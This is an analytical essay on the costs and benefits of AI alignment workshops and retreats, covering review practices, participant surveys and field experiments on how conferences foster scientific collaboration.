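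The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear, a delay its organisers called "silly". They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also had little experience of peer review, gave priority to other work, and found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good. MIRI's reports from December 2013 had come out much faster, but as rough drafts.

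For the second issue, tied to ODYSSEY, the organisers set a target of two months or less and planned several changes:

- They would pay about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable.
- They would post submissions publicly during review, so that people with the right expertise could send in reviews unasked.
- One reviewer of each accepted paper would receive about $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", which tells potential readers what the paper contributes and where it is weak.

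The organisers of ODYSSEY planned to invite people with provisionally accepted papers to give featured talks at the conference, according to ILIAD's announcement (2025). The soft deadline for papers was 25 June, and the conference opened on 25 August.

The issue as a whole almost certainly missed its target. Members of the same circle are now setting up a permanent journal, and their plans for the Alignment journal include an account of the ODYSSEY reviews. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly, but follow-up replies were slow after the conference ended on 29 August, so some discussions were still going on more than two months after the deadline. The account gives no publication date, so we don't know how long the delay was. It is also unclear how much the money helped, since the approaching conference gave reviewers another reason to hurry. The organisers had not yet paid anyone when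 they wrote the account.

The reviewer abstracts seem to have worked better. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over them, but there was very little conflict. In one accepted paper, Abram Demski, a former MIRI workshop participant, proved that in certain decision problems an agent following updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. In the reviewer abstract, Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations track the year before, warns that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for novel mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". Herrmann also explains why the paper's definition of a fair decision problem could be useful elsewhere. A reader deciding whether to work through the dense formalism would learn more from this abstract than from the paper's acceptance.

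*An Alignment Journal* describes plans for a new journal that will publish papers as they are ready instead of waiting for an annual event. Its managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, eventually hope to take about a month over each paper. The journal's organisers acknowledge that conference deadlines motivate authors and reviewers, but think they can also make reviews sloppy. They hope that payments and periodic awards can provide that motivation instead.

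### What the events cost

Iliad's summer conferences were free to attend, and Iliad offered help with travel and lodging to those who needed it. In 2024, Lighthaven had beds in shared rooms for 60 per cent of participants. The 2025 Carnegie Mellon meeting was also free and included lunch and dinner, but participants had to arrange and pay for their own travel and lodging, which favours people who live nearby or whose employers will pay.

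The event pages of Iliad and FAR.AI give no budgets, but the organisers of the 2023 Australian unconference published theirs. They spent about AUD 1,850, nearly all of it on food, or AUD 45 per participant-day (roughly US$29 at the time). About AUD 520 of the total went on food for 19 people who didn't come, because the organisers had ordered for 60. The total is still close to the minimum for such an event, since a student group provided the rooms free and the organisers were volunteers. The AISUM25 organisers also worked unpaid, and expected to charge about AUD 50 for a ticket to cover part of the venue and catering costs. Neither figure helps much in estimating the cost of housing people in Berkeley for a week.

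Participants' time is probably a larger expense. Thirty-five people meeting at Carnegie Mellon for five days spend 175 researcher-days, not counting travel. An event the size of ODYSSEY takes at least 500, and the San Diego workshop took over 600 in only two days. If a researcher's day costs $500 in salary, the time spent at the Carnegie Mellon meeting is worth about $87,500. That is within the range of $50,000 to $200,000 that the new journal's organisers estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce.

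That comparison overstates what participants give up by attending if they would have spent part of the week on the same problems at home. They can continue that work at a meeting with plenty of free time, perhaps with better help, but they have to put it aside during two days of listening to 34 talks.

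## What do participants gain, and how strong is the evidence?

People who attend these events mostly report gaining useful contacts, and occasionally a collaborator. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the AI Safety Europe Retreat, a three-day unconference in Berlin in spring 2023. Of the 67 people who came, about half were students and half were already working, and all but one lived in Europe. Magdalena Wache, who organised the retreat with Carolin Basilowski, reports that they reserved several time slots for one-to-one conversations, and that many participants called these conversations the most valuable part.

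### The Europe Retreat's two surveys

At the end of the retreat, the organisers asked participants how many additional people in AI safety they would now feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour, such as half an hour discussing a research idea. The average was 6.7. This is a better question than whether people enjoyed themselves, but it doesn't show whether participants went on to ask for any favours. Nine people also named projects they meant to start.

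Four months later, the organisers asked about the retreat's impact, and 36 people replied. More than nine people had started projects. Wache had guessed that about five of the nine planned projects would survive once the initial enthusiasm wore off.

| Reported after four months | People | Share of the 36 who replied | Share of all 67 if nobody else did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made useful connections | 26 | 72% | 39% |
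| Got a better picture of the field | 13 | 36% | 19% |
| Began a research collaboration | 7 | 19% | 10% |
| Applied to SERI MATS, a mentored research programme | 5 | 14% | 7% |
| Started a field-building project | 4 | 11% | 6% |

The seven people who began collaborations are 19 per cent of those who replied. If none of the 31 people who did not reply began one, the seven are 10 per cent of everyone who attended. If those 31 began collaborations at the same rate as those who replied, the total would be about 13 people. The true figure is probably between seven and 13, because people with good news have more reason to answer a survey. But some collaborations may have gone uncounted, because the survey had a single free-text box and respondents could have forgotten to mention them. The seven people may also have begun as few as four collaborations, if they mostly paired up with each other.

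One respondent quit a job to move into AI safety. Another got experimental results that they thought they would not have got without advice from the retreat. The second case is the most direct evidence that the retreat caused new research, but it rests on one person's judgement of what would have happened otherwise. Wache left out projects and applications that people said they would have pursued anyway. This was sensible, but people can't always tell. For example, someone who applied to SERI MATS after a conversation in Berlin might have heard about it from someone else a month later.

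Three respondents said the retreat had changed little for them but thought they had helped others. Other participants had named all three as particularly helpful. If the organisers had only averaged how much each person benefited, these three would have lowered the score, even though the retreat would have been worse without them.

Wache suspects that a sense of community matters more than the tangible results, and that surveys measure it poorly because people remember concrete things more easily. If so, the evidence is weakest for the benefit Wache values most.

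### What newcomers learn from experienced researchers

*What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat* describes the same retreat from the perspective of a student who had just finished an introductory course. The student met many people and came away more motivated, but also exhausted and overwhelmed by new terminology. When someone spoke passionately about a technical approach, the student assumed it was well established, as it usually would be in academia. Often the approach came from a blog post written within the past three years, and nobody had yet investigated it thoroughly.

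The organisers had tried to prevent this kind of deference by encouraging people to ask basic questions and to leave sessions that weren't useful. Wache thinks it is easier to disagree when no one has the status of a speaker. The student's experience suggests that a confident manner can be enough to make a newcomer defer.

Lim, who came to AI safety from physics and industry, gives a more detailed account of such conversations at FAR.AI's London workshop in March 2026. Lim was studying how to evaluate machine unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Tests of a model's answers can't distinguish whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only learned to withhold it, so Lim wanted a measure based on the model's internals. The measure could use either the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, or its weights, which stay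 the same whatever the input. Lim asked many people why most researchers used activations, both in three or four booked one-to-ones a day and over coffee and meals.

Some preferred activations. Others described the trade-offs and asked Lim what the research question was. Lim found this more useful than any direct answer, because it meant deciding what the measure had to do before choosing a method. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, whose work overlapped closely with Lim's. That researcher had thought about the problem for longer, explained the limits of both approaches, and gave feedback as if he were reviewing a paper. During a coffee break, another researcher shared a paper she was working on and suggested that Lim get in touch after the fellowship about a possible collaboration.

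The referral is probably the hardest of these to get another way, because Lim would have had to find out which expert to email before writing from home. Still, this is one person's experience at a selective event. Lim estimates that FAR.AI invited about 15 per cent of the applicants from the same fellowship, and thinks this made people more willing to talk to a newcomer. Lim also wrote the account in the month of the workshop, too early to know whether the collaboration would happen.

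### What experienced researchers gain

FAR.AI's page for the *London Alignment Workshop* lists Owain Evans of Truthful AI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research among the speakers. Such people already know most of the researchers they need, so what they gain is less obvious. A commenter raised a similar question about the Europe Retreat, asking Wache why working researchers would travel to Germany to meet junior people who might have "terrible/obvious ideas".

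Wache, then an independent researcher, replied that most new contacts make little difference but a few matter a great deal. Someone who knows 200 people in the field can still benefit from meeting ten more if one of them becomes a good collaborator. Approaching someone at an event is also easier than arranging a call, which seems to need a reason, and either person can leave if the conversation goes nowhere.

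This is plausible for someone at Wache's stage; Wache was also a SERI MATS scholar at the time. It is less clearly true of a senior researcher whom dozens of people want to consult, since each conversation takes time from the researcher's own work. Senior researchers may gain in other ways, such as spotting people to hire, as MIRI did at its workshops, or finding someone to take on a problem they have no time for. The researcher who reviewed Lim's project may have gained a well-informed colleague on a question he cared about.

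First-hand accounts are likely to overrepresent newcomers' gains, because someone changing careers has more reason to write about a first workshop than an established researcher who may attend several a year. FAR.AI's off-the-record rule also makes it harder for participants to describe what was useful about a particular conversation.

### AFFINE's month in Bohemia

AFFINE gave participants much more time. According to its call for applications, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, the seminar was to run from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, near Prague. It was mainly meant to give promising newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the alignment problem. The minimum budget in Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* was $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of the thirty people who eventually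 took part. Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants learned mostly from each other, using an app to list topics they were willing to explain.

*AFFINE a retrospective* reports that a month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from it, and would consider asking more than ten for small favours. The organisers don't give the number of replies, and they warn readers not to take the figures too seriously.

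The recommendation score is hard to interpret, because people who volunteer for a month of alignment theory are likely to enjoy it. MIRI's first-time participants were nearly as happy in 2013, with a median of 8.5, but little independent research followed. The contact figures are more informative. AFFINE lasted about ten times as long as the Europe Retreat, but the number of people participants would ask for a favour was perhaps only 50% larger. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys differed in wording and timing, but it suggests that making more contacts is a poor reason to hold a longer event. With only thirty participants, people soon run out of new people to meet, and the later weeks are useful mainly for getting to know the same people and problems better.

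The organisers' main difficulty was persuading participants to stop producing visible results. Participants did not believe the organisers' assurance that nobody would judge them on output. One attendee recalls that the organisers called a mandatory session halfway through and told everyone to stop, because they were focusing far too much on legible output and too little on the alignment problem. The organisers concluded that they should have stated the goal plainly from the start. Next time, they also want fewer scheduled activities and more time for thinking at a whiteboard.

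The seminar's organizers believe participants eventually thought more freely, but admit they can't measure this. Their evidence is the number of whiteboards people filled. Participants working on governance and public communication found the seminar much more useful than governance events they had attended, a result the organizers had not planned for.

### Should people leave the well-specified problems to AI?

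AFFINE's organisers argue that newcomers should learn to frame problems because AI is improving fastest at problems that someone has already framed. Coding and technical mathematics have clear tests of success, which makes good work easier to reward in training, but alignment researchers still lack satisfactory concepts of values and goals. If AI takes over the well-specified work, progress will depend on people who can find the right questions.

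Recent results in mathematics support the first part of this argument. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, followed a day later. Earlier that year, someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. People had posed both problems decades earlier and agreed on what would settle them.

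But these results don't show that AI is bad at framing problems, because mathematicians supplied the questions and the models' ability to think of good ones wasn't tested. Even if AI is worse at framing now, the gap might close before someone who began learning in 2026 became good at it.

The organisers also have an argument that depends less on this gap, which is that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work you could not do yourself. Suppose an AI system proposes a definition of what it means to defer to users, and proves that a certain design satisfies it. Lean can check the proof, but a person still has to judge whether the definition describes what users need. That is a good reason to want people who understand the problem deeply, but a survey one month later is too early to show whether a month at the chateau in Bohemia produces them.

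### Random rooms at Harvard

None of these surveys compares participants with similar people who stayed at home, but researchers studying science in general have made such comparisons. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, reports the cleanest one, an experiment at Harvard Medical School run as part of a competition for medical imaging grants. To apply, people had to attend one of three evening events, and 402 took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to breakout rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes presenting posters of their ideas and looking at each other's.

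Two people in the same room were, on average, no more alike than two people in different rooms on the same night, so any difference in how often they applied for a grant together was probably due to the time in the room. About 0.28 per cent of same-room pairs applied together, compared with 0.16 per cent of pairs in different rooms, an increase of 75 per cent. This amounted to 19 same-room pairs, of which about 11 would have applied together anyway.

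Eight extra pairs is a small number to base a conclusion on. The result was statistically significant only at the 5 or 10 per cent level, depending on the model, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from 4 to 112 per cent. The increase seemed to come mainly from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, whose chance of applying together rose from 0.35 to 0.94 per cent. Reviewers scored the same-room applications no higher than the others, and the researchers did not track what the teams published.

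### The conference that Hurricane Isaac stopped

In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching New Orleans. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin knew who would have met there. *Lost in the Storm* (2018) measures how often participants later wrote papers together, and compares the change in 2012 with the change at a similar conference in the Midwest that went ahead.

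In a typical year, about 15 per cent of participants later wrote a paper with someone else on the programme, excluding co-authors of the paper they presented. The cancellation reduced this by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. The researchers estimate that 76 collaborating pairs never formed. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* describes these as 76 lost papers, out of an expected 624, but pairs and papers are different counts, since a paper by three participants contains three pairs. The losses were clearest between people at different institutions and between people presenting on the same broad theme.

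Counting the collaborations that follow a retreat can overstate its effect. Most of the people who would have written with a fellow participant did so even though the conference never took place, so a simple count of later collaborations would have been several times the conference's real effect. The researchers also found no clear fall in the total number of papers that participants published. People who lost a possible co-author at the conference may have found one elsewhere, though that pattern in the estimates could be due to chance.

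The meeting may still have led to better pairings. When participants in the cancelled conference did publish together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average, out of 149. Presenting a paper also raised its chance of being cited within two years by five percentage points, according to *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2016), which used the same cancellation.

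### Three-day meetings of about sixty scientists

Because of their size, the Scialog conferences are a better model for a small retreat than the American Political Science Association's meeting, which draws about 3,000 presenters. Each Scialog conference brings together about 50 early-career scientists and 10 senior ones for three days, and organisers assign them to discussion groups. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and write proposals, some of which receive funding.

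Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, studied four of these conferences. Pairs who teamed up had spent 63 per cent more time interacting in the assigned sessions than other pairs, after adjusting for group size. To test whether this was only because the organisers had matched compatible people, the researchers reconstructed 2,500 other timetables for one conference that the organisers' software had rated about as highly as the real one. If the sessions made no difference, the eventual collaborators should have had about as much time together in these alternatives, but they would have had less in more than 99 per cent of them.

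Among pairs who had not known each other before, sharing a session of three or four people multiplied the odds of collaborating by 8.7. The effect was far larger than at Harvard, perhaps because the groups were smaller and everyone was expected to find a team by the end. But neither time together nor previous acquaintance had a significant effect on whether a team's proposal won funding.

*Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026), a newer analysis of the same four conferences, looks at teams of three. Half an hour together in a group of three was associated with a 22-fold increase in the odds that those three would form a team, compared with a 2.4-fold increase for an equivalent amount of contact between only two of them. Only 52 of about 114,000 possible trios formed teams, and the analysis does not by itself show causation.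 But it suggests that organisers who want small teams to form should schedule some discussions for three or four people as well as one-to-ones.

### What carries over to alignment events

Putting people in a small group together makes them more likely to collaborate, and this is the result most likely to carry over to alignment retreats. Alignment researchers may gain more than the Harvard scientists did, because those at the Europe Retreat lived in many countries, while the Harvard scientists mostly worked within a few miles of each other. But the Harvard and Scialog participants could apply for grant money within weeks or days. Most alignment retreats offer no such funding, so fewer conversations may turn into projects.

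The evidence about research quality is much weaker. Only the hurricane study found an improvement, and it measured quality by journal rank, which is crude, especially in a field where much of the work appears on forums. None of these studies tested whether spending a few days together helps people solve a hard conceptual problem, as the four researchers at MIRI's first workshop did.

Organisers could get better evidence by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants and following up both those they admit and those they turn away. Campos and colleagues cite a randomised trial that economists ran of a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors. One retreat would be too small for such a trial, so organisers would have to pool results from several events. They would need about 200 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share who start collaborations.

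Randomising the discussion groups within an event would be easier. Sixty-seven people form 2,211 possible pairs, so a single retreat could be enough to detect an effect as large as the one at Scialog. Organisers would only need to record who was in each group and ask everyone a year later whom they had worked with.
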